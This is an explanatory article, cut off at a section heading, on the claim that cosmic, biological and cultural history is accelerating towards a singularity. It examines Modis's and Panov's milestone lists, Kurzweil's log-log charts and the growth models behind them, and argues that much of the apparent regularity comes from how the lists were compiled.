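# Accelerating change across cosmic, biological and cultural history

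## The claim that all of history is speeding up

Accelerating change is the idea that the major events in the history of life and human culture have come at ever shorter intervals. Roughly two billion years passed between the first life and the first complex cells, a few thousand between farming and writing, and about fourteen between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Some authors start the series earlier, with the formation of the Milky Way. Several of them hold that the whole series follows a single trend, which culminates in the first half of the twenty-first century at a point they call the singularity. The idea has followers in futures studies and in Big History, a field that treats the cosmos, the Earth, life and humanity as one continuous history.

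### The claim in four parts

The best-known version comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted milestones (events that a list maker considers major steps) from the origin of life to the personal computer, comparing how long ago each happened with the time until the next. On axes that compress large numbers, the points lie close to a straight line that continues from biology into technology without a visible break. He concludes that technology continues biological evolution, and that before the middle of this century its pace will look to unenhanced humans like a rupture in history. Korotayev and LePoire make a stronger mathematical claim in *The Singularity in Big History*. They write that a series of events from the emergence of the Galaxy to the decoding of DNA fits an "extremely simple mathematical function" with a singularity around 2029.

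At full strength, then, the claim makes four assertions:

1. The intervals between major events have shrunk.
2. They have shrunk by one rule, from the first life (or the Galaxy) to the computer.
3. A common cause lies behind the rule.
4. The rule points to a singularity within a few decades.

Each of these can be false even if everything above it in the list is true. For instance, intervals might shrink without following one rule. The economist Robin Hanson estimated world output over the last two million years and found that a combination of three exponential growth modes fitted it well, while a single hyperbola did worse. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) gives the doubling times of these modes as 224,000 years for the hunting era, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. In this model, the growth rate hardly changes within each era, so the acceleration across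 the whole record consists of two jumps of about two orders of magnitude each.

Changes that follow the same rule may still have different causes. Genes change by mutation and selection, and cultures by learning and copying, so the two could follow similar curves for unrelated reasons. The regularity might also come from the way people remember and compile events. Even if there is a common cause, it might stop operating. Korotayev and LePoire accept the fitted curve and propose a cause for it, but they see no reason to expect unprecedented acceleration near 2029. They interpret that date as an inflection point, after which global evolution begins a long slowdown.

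The word "all" is also too broad, as proponents themselves acknowledge. *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, by Panov, LePoire and colleagues, divides the history of the universe into two "arms". Change slowed down along the earlier arm: quarks bound into protons and neutrons, and much else happened, within three minutes of the Big Bang, whereas matter took far longer to condense into galaxies. Only the arm that begins with life speeds up. A list that starts with the Galaxy therefore takes its first entry from the arm that was slowing down, and a rule covering both arms must account for the slowdown as well as the acceleration.

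### Where the idea came from

Attempts to put numbers on the acceleration are more than a century old. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated dates for a coming change of phase in human thought. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955, the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin described evolution as converging on a final point. The word "singularity" goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In the 1958 memorial article *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about technical progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race".

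A separate line of argument started from machines. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" among machines that design better machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of a technological singularity in *Omni* magazine in 1983, and the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast machines beyond human intelligence in *Mind Children* in 1988. Vinge (1993) gave the idea its standard statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Kurzweil (2001) joined the two lines in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, which presents the computer as the latest stage of a process that began with the first cells.

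### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

"Speeding up" covers several kinds of growth, and they lead to very different futures.

In exponential growth a quantity *x* grows in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = r·x, which gives x(t) = x₀·e^(rt).

The doubling time is constant, at about 0.69/r. Kurzweil holds that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade. After a century, or ten doublings, the rate would be 1,024 times its starting value. The century's total progress would equal about 15,000 years at the starting rate (he puts it on the order of 20,000). That total is large but finite, and it would still be finite after another thousand years of the same growth.

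In hyperbolic growth the quantity grows in proportion to its own square:

dx/dt = x²/C, which gives x(t) = C/(t* − t).

In the formula C/(t* − t), t* is a date, and the denominator goes to zero as t approaches it. Suppose the first doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25, and so on. All the doublings happen within 200 years, because 100 + 50 + 25 + … adds up to 200. With C and t* both set to 200, the quantity starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 100, 4 in year 150, 8 in year 175 and 200 in year 199. In year 200 the formula has no value. An exponential that also doubled in the first 100 years would reach 4 in year 200. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this family to world population.

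The border between the two kinds is sharp. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out what happens when growth is proportional to *x* raised to some power between 1 and 2. He wrote the power as (n+1)/n and started from x = 1, which gives

x(t) = (n/(n − t))ⁿ,

an expression that becomes infinite at t = n. A power of 2 puts the infinity at t = 1, a power of 1.1 at t = 10, a power of 1.01 at t = 100. Only at a power of exactly 1 does it vanish, and there the formula turns into the ordinary exponential. This is awkward for anyone with real data. Growth with a power of 1.01 stays close to a plain exponential for a long time, although one of them has a final date and the other has none.

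A shrinking doubling time is also not enough to produce an infinity. Moravec also tried growth proportional to x·(1 + log x), whose solution is the double exponential e^(eᵗ − 1). Its doubling time keeps shrinking, but late in the curve it shrinks only about as fast as the terms of the series 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, whose sum has no limit. The curve therefore has a finite value on every date, even though it eventually outgrows any exponential.

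Logistic growth starts like an exponential and then meets a ceiling, K:

dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K), which gives x(t) = K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))).

A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000, a growth rate of 10 per cent a year and a midpoint t₀ in year 100 reaches about 7 in year 50, 18 in year 60, 500 in year 100 and 993 in year 150. Between years 50 and 60 it grows by a factor of 2.69, where a pure exponential would grow by 2.72, so an observer at that stage would have little chance of noticing the ceiling. Growth accelerates until the midpoint, the inflection point, and decelerates after it. In Sandberg's interpretation, *x* is knowledge and K is everything that can be known. Each discovery leaves fewer to make, and the "singularity" is the historically brief passage from knowing little to knowing nearly everything.

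### Logarithmic scales

Events that range from decades to billions of years ago do not fit on an ordinary time line. If one millimetre stands for ten years, the last thousand years take up ten centimetres, and the origin of life, some four billion years ago, lies 400 kilometres away.

A logarithmic scale solves this by making equal steps multiply the number of years instead of adding to it. If a ruler has marks one centimetre apart, labelled 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago, the next marks are 10,000 and 100,000, and the origin of life is less than nine centimetres from the first mark. The centimetre between 10 and 100 covers ninety years and the next covers nine hundred, so the recent past gets far more room per year than the distant past. The present never appears on the ruler, because the marks in the other direction would be one year ago, a tenth of a year ago, a hundredth of a year ago and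 so on, without ever reaching zero.

Kurzweil used such a scale for both axes, the age of each event and the wait until the next, which makes his graph a log-log plot. Suppose that events fall 200, 100, 50 and 25 years before some final date. The waits between them are 100, 50 and 25 years, each half of the time that remained. Both the time remaining and the wait halve from one event to the next, so the points move the same distance along each axis and form a straight line. The doublings in the hyperbolic example fall on the same dates, and the milestone rate, the number of milestones per year, rises as a hyperbola.

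An exponential would look different on the same axes. If the milestone rate had doubled every decade for the last thousand years, it would have doubled a hundred times, and the waits between milestones around the year 1000 would have been about 10³⁰ times longer than today's. Kurzweil himself estimates that a paradigm shift took a century or two then and takes a few years now. So the doubling time cannot have been constant along the whole line. Either it has been falling, or "exponential" is only a loose word for acceleration.

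### The two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops having a finite value. Kurzweil's example is y = 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. If a fitted growth formula has such a point, the date at which it occurs is t*, the formula's mathematical singularity.

The technological singularity is a supposed period in which technical change becomes too fast for people to follow or control. Vinge attributed it to the creation, by technology, of entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he explained the name as an analogy in his 2005 conference slides, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. The term is now used more broadly. Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature, including accelerating change, an intelligence explosion, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and the inflection point of a logistic curve. He also lists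 progress that becomes infinite in finite time, but remarks that few people, if any, think this plausible.

Neither kind of singularity implies the other. Sandberg describes a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence improves at a steady pace from a very low start. The machines impress nobody for a long time, then cross the comparatively narrow range of human ability and exceed it. This would be a technological singularity without acceleration. Conversely, a formula with an infinity in it may describe the past well and fail shortly before t*. Panov and colleagues take this view of their own curve. They hold that the singular point is unattainable, so the mode of evolution has to change before it is reached. Sandberg compares the infinities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of a theory without discrediting it elsewhere. On this argument, the fact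 that nothing real becomes infinite is not enough reason to dismiss the forecasts.

Much popular writing confuses the two meanings, and Kurzweil's vocabulary has made that easy. He calls the trend exponential, sometimes "double" exponential, but neither curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil acknowledged this in 2001, writing that growth rates "remain finite" with no mathematical discontinuity, and that the break exists for contemporary humans, who cannot keep up. In an exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Sandberg quotes, he found it hard to justify knowledge growing at a rate proportional to its own size raised to a power above 1. He also thought infinite information unlikely enough to tentatively rule out anything faster than a double exponential. His date of 2045 therefore comes from a threshold, which *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on a University of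 Southern California site, describes as the point when people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The same essay derives the name "singularity" from a function that goes to infinity, yet describes the trend as exponential. Critics confuse the two meanings as well. *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), which attacks the whole idea, presents the singularity as the logical conclusion of exponential growth.

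A hyperbola fitted to the data has a final date that anyone can calculate, but an exponential has none, so a forecaster who relies on one has to choose a level that counts as "too fast" and defend the choice. Sandberg adds that historical curves can neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, because fitting one presupposes a large process already under way, whereas an intelligence explosion would begin with the machines that cause it.

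### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on the four assertions:

- lists of milestones that historians, scientists and reference works have compiled, the main ground for saying that intervals shrink;
- curves that authors have fitted to those lists, from which they derive the single rule and its final date;
- the major transitions of evolutionary biology, changes in how living things store and transmit information or merge into new individuals, which biologists select for reasons unrelated to their timing;
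- physical measures of complexity, above all the energy that flows through each gram of a system per second;
- counts of fossil diversity, which do not depend on anyone's judgement of which events were important;
- theories of why change should speed up, on which the case for a common cause rests.

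## How the lists of milestones were compiled

The charts and curves in this debate come largely from two lists of milestones. Theodore Modis, a physicist who founded a forecasting consultancy in Switzerland, published one in 2002, and Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, published the other soon afterwards. Both had to decide which events to count, when they happened and which to merge. These decisions determine the intervals between milestones, and all later calculations depend on those intervals.

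### Thirteen lists

Modis wanted to know how the complexity of the world has grown. Complexity has no agreed measure, so he looked for a substitute and found it in punctuated equilibrium. The palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould put forward this theory in 1972. It holds that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. Modis reasoned that if complexity also grows in steps, the great turning points of history mark those steps, and their spacing gives information about how complexity has grown.

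In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) recounts that he began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. A logistic curve described them well, but critics objected that the choice of events could be biased. He then looked for lists that other people had made and kept twelve. They were the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar; timelines from the American Museum of Natural History, the University of Arizona and a biochemist at the University of Memphis; a list of important events in the history of life from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*; a set that the biochemist and Nobel laureate Paul Boyer sent him; a *Scientific American* article and a book on the history of the universe; a table from a 1991 symposium on the history of life and a chapter on human evolution from the same volume; and two books on human origins.

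The thirteenth list, of 25 milestones, was his own. He thought his research had prepared him to draw up a defensible set, and he needed data on the twentieth century, which he said only Sagan's list among the other twelve had covered. He had sought outside lists to keep his own judgement out of the data, but the data for the most recent period still depend on it. Apart from entries that simply mark the present, the two latest dates across all the lists are 50 years ago (DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy) and 5 years ago (the Internet and the human genome). Both appear only in his list, and any statement about how fast milestones arrive today depends on them.

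Only Boyer and Modis directly answered the question of which 25 milestones in the evolution of the universe mattered most. The other compilers drew up timelines to put events in perspective, and Modis treated the events they included as their answers to the same question. That interpretation fits some of the lists poorly. Three cover only primates and humans, and one of these is a series of fourteen hominid species, whose compilers are unlikely to have considered *Homo ergaster* as important as the origin of life. Modis compensated by scaling the lists so that each contributes the same total complexity over the same stretch of time, which gives less weight to an entry on a crowded list.

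Sagan's list, the longest, comes from his Cosmic Calendar, which compresses the history of the universe into one year, with the Big Bang on 1 January and the present at midnight on 31 December. If the universe is 15 billion years old, a day on the calendar lasts about 41 million years and a second about 475 years. Modis noticed that Sagan seemed to fill the calendar unit by unit, reporting something for each slot regardless of how the events were spaced in time. The converted dates support this. Fifteen consecutive entries, from the first worms to the frontal lobes of primates, fall one day apart, and the last eleven, from the first dynasties of Sumer to space exploration, fall one second apart. The calendar's units therefore determine the spacing of more than half of the 47 entries. The format also shifts the dates of events. Sagan's list puts the extinction of the dinosaurs on the same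 day as the first flowers, 120 million years ago, while the museum's timeline puts it at 65 million years ago.

Modis also assigned the year numbers for Sagan's, the museum's and Boyer's lists. In his appendix, two of Boyer's entries, the first humans and the widespread use of stone tools, have the same wording and dates as Sagan's, so they are hardly independent confirmation. Sources that give their own dates often disagree. Their dates for the mastery of fire range from 230,000 to 1.3 million years ago, and those for the invention of writing from 5,000 to 40,000 years ago.

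### From 302 dates to 28 milestones

Modis counted 302 dates in the pooled lists, although the lists in his appendix hold only 285 entries. To get a single date for each major event, he drew a histogram, a chart that divides a scale into buckets and shows how many cases fall into each. His buckets widened by a constant factor going back in time. If the first bucket ran from 10 to 30 years ago, the second would run from 30 to 90 years ago, and the nineteenth from 3.9 billion to 11.6 billion years ago.

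Modis first plotted the dates on several ordinary time lines and saw that they clustered. He then chose the buckets so that each contained one cluster, and took the date at the peak of each cluster as a "canonical" milestone. This gave 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

He insists that this choice was not arbitrary, because the clusters were there before the buckets. Some of them surely were, since most of the lists that go back far enough have an entry for the first life or the oldest fossils between three and four billion years ago. But the method itself produces part of the regularity in the milestones' spacing. If buckets widen by a constant factor and yield one milestone each, the ages of successive milestones will differ by roughly that factor, whichever events go in, as long as no bucket is empty. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev,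 2018) reprints the canonical dates without the Big Bang. Each milestone in that list is between 1.5 and 4 times as old as the next, except at the end, where the ages are 50 years and 5.

Averaging also produces dates that don't match any actual event. One canonical milestone, dated to 54.6 million years ago, combines the first primates with the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, which happened some ten million years earlier. Another, dated to 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion, the rapid appearance of most major groups of animals, with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles. Modis's own list dates the explosion to 530 million years ago. Such shifts are small on a graph that spans nine powers of ten, but they matter to anyone who treats the milestones as real events with measured intervals between them.

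Two other milestones have stranger origins. Canonical milestone 18 is "techniques for starting fire", 19,200 years ago, but no list in the appendix has fire-starting near that date. Modis's own list groups it with agriculture, 10,000 years ago. The entry closest to 19,200 is Sagan's for the invention of agriculture, which has its own canonical milestone at 11,000. Milestone 22 combines the invention of zero, the fall of Rome and the Muslim conquests, 1,440 years ago. These three events share a date because they fall in the same second on Sagan's calendar. No other list has an entry between 700 and 1,900 years ago, so at least one canonical milestone exists because of the fault Modis had identified in Sagan's list.

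All these ages are supposed to be counted back from the year 2000. Korotayev suspects that Modis compiled some of the dates a few years earlier and never adjusted them, since a few are hard to explain otherwise. An error of three years would be negligible for the Renaissance but more than half the age of the Internet milestone.

### Equal importance

Modis still had to turn dates into complexity. He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds, multiplied by the time until the next milestone:

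importance = complexity × duration.

His reasoning was that an event matters more if it changes more, and also if the world it creates lasts longer before something else changes it. He then assumed that all canonical milestones are equally important. With *I* for this common importance and ΔTᵢ for the interval that follows milestone *i*, the complexity it adds is

ΔCᵢ = I/ΔTᵢ.

The value of *I* is arbitrary, so only the intervals between milestones matter. The Renaissance milestone came 314 years before the industrial revolution, and the milestone of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy came 45 years before the Internet. The formula assigns the later milestone about seven times as much added complexity as the Renaissance. The origin of life came two billion years before the first complex cells, so the formula assigns the milestone of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy about 44 million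 times as much added complexity as the origin of life.

Modis calculates complexity by multiplying the milestone rate (one divided by the interval between milestones) by a constant, without measuring the complexity of things such as cells or transistors. A graph in which complexity rises steeply towards the present therefore cannot support the claim that milestones are crowding together, because it plots the same information in different units.

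The case for acceleration depends on the assumption that the milestones are equally important. If the recent ones are less important than the old ones, the short intervals at the end of the list show only that the compiler lowered his standard for including events. Modis defended the assumption with Pareto's rule, according to which 20 per cent of the milestones account for 80 per cent of the complexity. He argued that an analysis restricted to the most important milestones compares events of similar importance, because their average importance is large and the spread around it is relatively small.

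Pareto's rule implies the opposite, because in a distribution that follows it throughout, the top fifth is as unequal as the whole. A fifth of the top fifth, or 4 per cent of all milestones, would account for 64 per cent of the total importance. Selecting the greatest events would then leave a few that are far more important than the rest. The canonical list appears to be this uneven. Modis specifies that when several events share a date, the importance of the milestone is the sum of theirs. Yet the calculation gives equal weight to the milestone at 430 million years ago, which includes the Cambrian explosion and the move of plants and animals onto land, and the one at 19,200 years ago, which includes a better way to light a fire.

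Modis has never claimed much precision for the assumption. In 2002 he warned that his measures of fit could not reflect the errors it introduced, and in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) called it a simplification and the whole approach a heuristic. He still finds the assumption defensible because he chose each milestone for having transformed what came after. Choosing them this way ensures that every milestone passes some threshold of importance, but it does not limit how far above that threshold any of them may lie.

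### Panov's biospheric revolutions

Panov compiled his own list rather than averaging other people's. He regarded the history of life and of civilisation as one continuous process and looked for its "biospheric revolutions", the transitions between its phases. He identified them using criteria proposed by the historian Akop Nazaretyan and dates from the literature on fossils and on history. In *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, Panov (2005) writes that there is "no exact method" of selecting the revolutions, offers his list as a hypothesis for discussion, and says that each date could move by up to 30 per cent without harm to his analysis.

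The English list has nineteen entries, from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950. A Russian version from the same year adds a twentieth, the collapse of the Communist bloc and the globalisation of information in 1991. Many of the entries are the starts of periods that scholars already used: the Palaeozoic, Mesozoic and Cenozoic eras in geology, the Acheulean and Mousterian cultures in archaeology, and antiquity, the Middle Ages and the modern period in history.

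The table compares eleven of Modis's canonical milestones with the closest entries on Panov's English list. Ages are in years before 2000.

| Modis's milestone | Age | Closest entry on Panov's list | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life, formation of the Earth | 4 billion | Origin of life | 4 billion |
| First complex cells, sex, atmospheric oxygen | 2 billion | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion |
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | none | – |
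| Cambrian explosion, plants colonise land | 430 million | Cambrian explosion | 570 million |
| First flowering plants | 139 million | none | – |
| First primates, asteroid collision | 54.6 million | Dinosaurs die out, mammals take over | 66 million |
| Domestication of fire | 325,000 | Fire, *Homo erectus* | 700,000 |
| Invention of agriculture | 11,000 | Neolithic revolution | 9,000–12,000 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | Beginning of the Middle Ages | 1,500 |
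| Industrial revolution | 225 | Steam and electricity | 170 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | Information revolution | 50 |

Korotayev compared the two lists and found that only the origin of life has more or less the same name and the same date in both. At least seven of Modis's milestones have no counterpart in Panov's list. The match is weakest between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, where Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven. In that period, the first flowering plants appear only in Modis's list, and the standardised stone tools of the Acheulean only in Panov's. Korotayev also established from the reference lists and from correspondence with both men that they had worked without knowledge of each other and shared no sources.

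He considers it a strength of the evidence that nearly the same equation fits both lists, even though two people in different countries chose different events from different books. That rules out copying and makes it unlikely that the pattern depends on one person's choice of milestones.

The two lists are less independent than Korotayev suggests. He checked the bibliography of a Russian publication by Panov, but Panov's English article also cites the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which supplied one of Modis's thirteen lists (the two men used different entries in it). A more serious problem is that, for the human part of his list, Panov was largely measuring the periods of scholars who already believed that history was accelerating. For all seven entries from the Neolithic revolution onwards he cites the historian Igor Diakonov, and he describes his periods as those of Diakonov and the physicist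 Sergei Kapitza. By Panov's own account, Diakonov had already pointed out that social evolution was accelerating towards a "singularity of history", and Kapitza had estimated that each phase of human evolution was 2.5 to 3 times shorter than the one before. Panov's own fit gives a factor of 2.67, which he presents as confirmation of the earlier estimates.

The lists match only weakly, and if very different events produce the same curve, the curve may have little to do with the events. Korotayev does not pursue this possibility. Both authors wanted a short list that would cover some four billion years and still include the twentieth century, and such a list must have wide gaps between early events and narrow gaps between recent ones.

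### The sources of Kurzweil's charts

Kurzweil's charts brought these lists to a much wider audience. The opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, available online from the Kurzweil Library as *The Six Epochs* (2005), contains three log-log plots of milestones.

The best-known of them, "Countdown to Singularity", shows about twenty groups of events, and Kurzweil writes that it reflects his own view of the key developments. A page of notes with the same title on the book's website lists more than two dozen sources, from a study of carbon particles in ancient Greenland rocks to the timeline of the Computer History Museum. Such sources can support the date of an event, but not the decision to put the first reptiles and the telephone on the same list. The notes also do not match dates to sources, and Korotayev, who wanted to analyse the chart mathematically, gave up because he found the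 origin of its data "entirely obscure".

Kurzweil expected critics to say that he had picked events to fit his line, so he included a second chart that plots fifteen lists on the same axes. He argues that differences in the events and dates chosen for each list make the line thicker but do not change its direction. The sources he mentions include the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and Sagan.

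The chart's legend gives the sources of the fifteen lists. Thirteen are the lists in Modis's 2002 article, including his own. The fourteenth is a set of transitions by the physicist Richard Coren, which Modis reprinted in the same article after a reviewer drew his attention to it. The fifteenth is labelled "Modis 2003". Modis published an essay that year with the canonical milestones, and if these are what Kurzweil plotted, the fifteenth list is a digest of the first thirteen. The chart does answer the narrow charge that Kurzweil chose the events himself. But Modis chose which lists to collect, supplied the dates for three of them and wrote at least one, so the lists are closer to a single research project than to fifteen independent sources.

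The third chart shows the canonical milestones, with credit to Modis. Kurzweil describes the clustering as a way to remove "noise", such as disagreements about dates, and to reveal the underlying progression. This description is fair if each cluster contains several estimates of one event's date, but poor for a cluster that contains the first primates and an asteroid impact.

Modis objected to how Kurzweil used his work. He later recalled that the journal that had published his list asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book. In his review, *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accuses Kurzweil and his followers of failing to verify data meticulously and to estimate uncertainties. He agrees with Kurzweil on the milestones but disagrees about the future, preferring a logistic curve on which milestones soon start to arrive more slowly.

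### The list of 2025

More than twenty years later, Modis (2025) made a new list with the same method in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. It starts with the domestication of fire and so leaves out the cosmos and most of the history of life. He explains that the early milestones hardly affect the fitted curve and that a study of the human system alone is easier to defend. He also wanted more data on the twentieth century, where he had filled the gap by himself for the first list.

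Modis kept Sagan's calendar, Boyer's set and his own from the old collection, and now credits his own set jointly to himself and the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz. He then added 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he says he carefully verified and edited. To offset the subjectivity of his choices, he emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates in the sciences. He names two who contributed, the biochemist John Walker and the physician Peter Ratcliffe, along with two other scientists. Each of the four saw the list and suggested one or two additions, and Modis takes this as tacit approval of the rest.

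Modis again sorted the milestones, 128 in total, into widening buckets and obtained 14 canonical ones. As a check, he repeated the analysis with the 56 "major" milestones, those that occur at least twice in the data, and found much the same result. Two mentions are a weak test of importance here, because a language model is trained on existing texts, including timelines of great events. When ChatGPT and Sagan both list the printing press, the second mention may add very little evidence of its importance.

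Comparing the two lists shows how much the dates depend on the inputs. The 2002 list puts the emergence of *Homo sapiens* at 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire at 325,000. The 2025 list puts fire first, at 700,000 years ago, and *Homo sapiens* at about 267,000 (or 300,000, if only the major milestones count). It also omits two milestones that the old list included from this period, the differentiation of human DNA types and the techniques for starting fire. Averaging still produces odd dates. Modis himself points out that World War I is dated 1896 because it belongs to a scattered cluster of nineteen events whose average lies 104 years before 2000. From the invention of agriculture onwards, however, the new list has the same sequence of milestones as the old one, at similar dates.

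The last entry, which is new, covers artificial intelligence, big data and social media, and is dated "−23" years before 2000, which is 2023. Modis dates a milestone from when society began to feel its impact significantly, not from the first discovery. By that rule 2023 is a reasonable date for AI, though a late one for social media. The complexity of the Internet milestone depends on the 28 years between 1995 and 2023, so if Modis had dated AI ten years earlier, the formula would have given the Internet over 50 per cent more complexity. AI has no measured complexity yet, because by Modis's definition it depends on the date of a fifteenth milestone, which has not happened.

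## Why the plotted milestones fall on a straight line

The lists disagree about events and dates, but on Kurzweil's axes they form nearly the same straight line from the first life to the computer. Simple arithmetic explains much of this straightness, though many readers take the line as the main evidence that all of history follows one rule.

### The two axes

"Countdown to Singularity" plots on the horizontal axis each milestone's time before present, T, and on the vertical axis the interval to the next milestone on the same list. On Modis's canonical list, for example, the industrial revolution is 225 years old and modern physics followed 125 years later, so the point for the industrial revolution lies at 225 across and 125 up.

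Both axes are logarithmic, and the horizontal axis runs from the distant past on the left to the recent past on the right. The earliest events lie at the top left, and the line descends towards computers at the bottom right. The newest milestone on a list has no point, because nothing has followed it yet. For this reason, the plot of the canonical list omits the Internet, and its last point is DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, 50 years before 2000.

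Panov and Korotayev plot the milestone rate instead of the interval, which turns the graph upside down without changing its content.

### Where the slope comes from

Suppose that every milestone on a list is r times as old as the next one. After a milestone of age T, the next has age T/r, so

interval = T − T/r = T(1 − 1/r).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(interval) = log T + log(1 − 1/r).

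This is a straight line with a slope of exactly 1, so when T falls by a factor of ten, the interval does too. The ratio r affects only the height of the line, and the calculation does not depend on what the events are. Popes who reigned 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago would also fall on a line with this slope.

Pierre de Vries published this derivation on his blog in January 2006, in *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts*. He imagined a list maker who places events at regular distances along a logarithmic ruler. Equal distances on such a ruler mean equal ratios between ages, so the interval is proportional to T. His argument depends on this algebra, but he also fitted a line to Modis's dates on ordinary axes and obtained an R-squared of 0.7, meaning that the line accounts for 70% of the vertical variation. On ordinary axes a few events billions of years old outweigh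 all the others, so the 0.7 is weak evidence about the rest of the list.

The ratio varies in real lists, but the points are still confined. Each milestone falls between the previous one and the present, so the interval between two milestones can never be longer than T, the age of the earlier one. Every point therefore lies on or below the diagonal where the interval equals T. A point can lie far below it only if two milestones are close together compared with their age, and a list of two dozen events covering billions of years has few such pairs.

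These limits keep the slope close to 1. Korotayev fitted an exponent (the slope, apart from its sign) of 1.003 to the canonical milestones and 1.01 to Panov's, and found it impressive that both were so close to 1. But if the interval is half of T for an event 50 years ago, a slope of 1.1 would make the interval after the formation of the Milky Way, ten billion years ago, about 34 billion years, which is impossible. A slope of 0.9 would make it about 740 million years, and the list would need more than twenty milestones between ten billion and one billion years ago, compared with about three in the most recent tenfold stretch. A short list that includes both the formation of the Galaxy and the Internet will therefore have a slope near 1.

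### The canonical milestones in numbers

Dividing each interval by T shows how closely the canonical list follows the pattern. The table gives the dates of twelve milestones from the list, in years before 2000.

| Milestone | T | Interval | Interval ÷ T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 10 billion | 6 billion | 0.60 |
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 0.50 |
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 220 million | 0.51 |
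| First mammals | 210 million | 71 million | 0.34 |
| First primates, asteroid collision | 54.6 million | 26.1 million | 0.48 |
| First orangutan | 16.5 million | 11.4 million | 0.69 |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.645 million | 0.75 |
| Domestication of fire | 325,000 | 125,000 | 0.38 |
| Invention of agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 0.55 |
| Renaissance | 539 | 314 | 0.58 |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 0.56 |
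| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

T shrinks by a factor of 200 million from the top of the table to the bottom, while the ratio in the last column stays within a factor of three. The full list has 27 intervals, and 25 of the ratios lie between 0.35 and 0.75. So the next milestone usually comes when roughly half of the remaining time to the present has passed.

The graph also makes differences look small. As Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) points out, doubling or halving a value barely moves its point on a log-log chart. On an axis of nine powers of ten, a factor of two takes up about 3 per cent of the length. The same post questions Kurzweil's treatment of the telephone, electricity and radio as one event. If he had listed them separately, about fifteen years apart, some intervals would have shrunk from roughly half of T to about 15 per cent of it,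 and the points would have dropped visibly below the line.

### What the constant C measures

Korotayev's equation for the milestone rate is C/(t* − t), where t* is the fitted final date. He obtained a C of 2.054 for the canonical milestones and 1.886 for Panov's list, and he took the closeness of the two values as one more sign of a common law. The derivation above gives C a humbler meaning. For all but the most recent milestones, the time to t* is nearly the same as T. The rate is one divided by the interval, so

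C = 1/(1 − 1/r) = r/(r − 1).

The ratio r in turn depends on how many milestones the compiler put into each tenfold stretch of time:

| Milestones per tenfold stretch | r | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 1.46 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.87 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 2.71 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 4.86 |

The canonical list has 25 steps from the Milky Way to 1950, or three per tenfold stretch, so its C should be about 1.87. Panov's list has 2.3 per tenfold stretch, so its C should be about 1.57. The fitted values are somewhat higher, partly because uneven spacing raises C and partly because Korotayev's exponents are slightly above 1. With the exponent set to exactly 1, the same fit gives 1.97 and 1.67. The two constants are similar because the two men listed a similar number of steps per tenfold stretch.

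A compiler who listed more closely spaced milestones would have obtained a larger constant. Wikipedia's *Detailed logarithmic timeline* divides the history of the universe into rows, each of which covers about 21 per cent of the time from the start of that row to the present. Picking an event at the start of every row would give a perfectly straight line with a C of nearly 5, but this would reflect only the percentage used to divide the rows.

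Korotayev describes the equation's "physical sense" by saying that milestones came at a rate of about one per century around the year 1800, one per millennium around the year 1, and one per billion years around two billion years ago. This describes the lists accurately, but it restates the log-uniform spacing with C rounded to 2.

His equation also overstates the number of milestones. If it is read as a growth law with C at 2.054, it gives about 38 new milestones between the Milky Way and 1950, but the canonical list has 25. The excess arises because he plots the average rate over each interval at the interval's beginning, when a rising rate would still have been lower. The gaps are so wide that the difference is large, so C depends on this plotting convention as well as on the compiler's thoroughness.

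### Correlations between quantities that share a term

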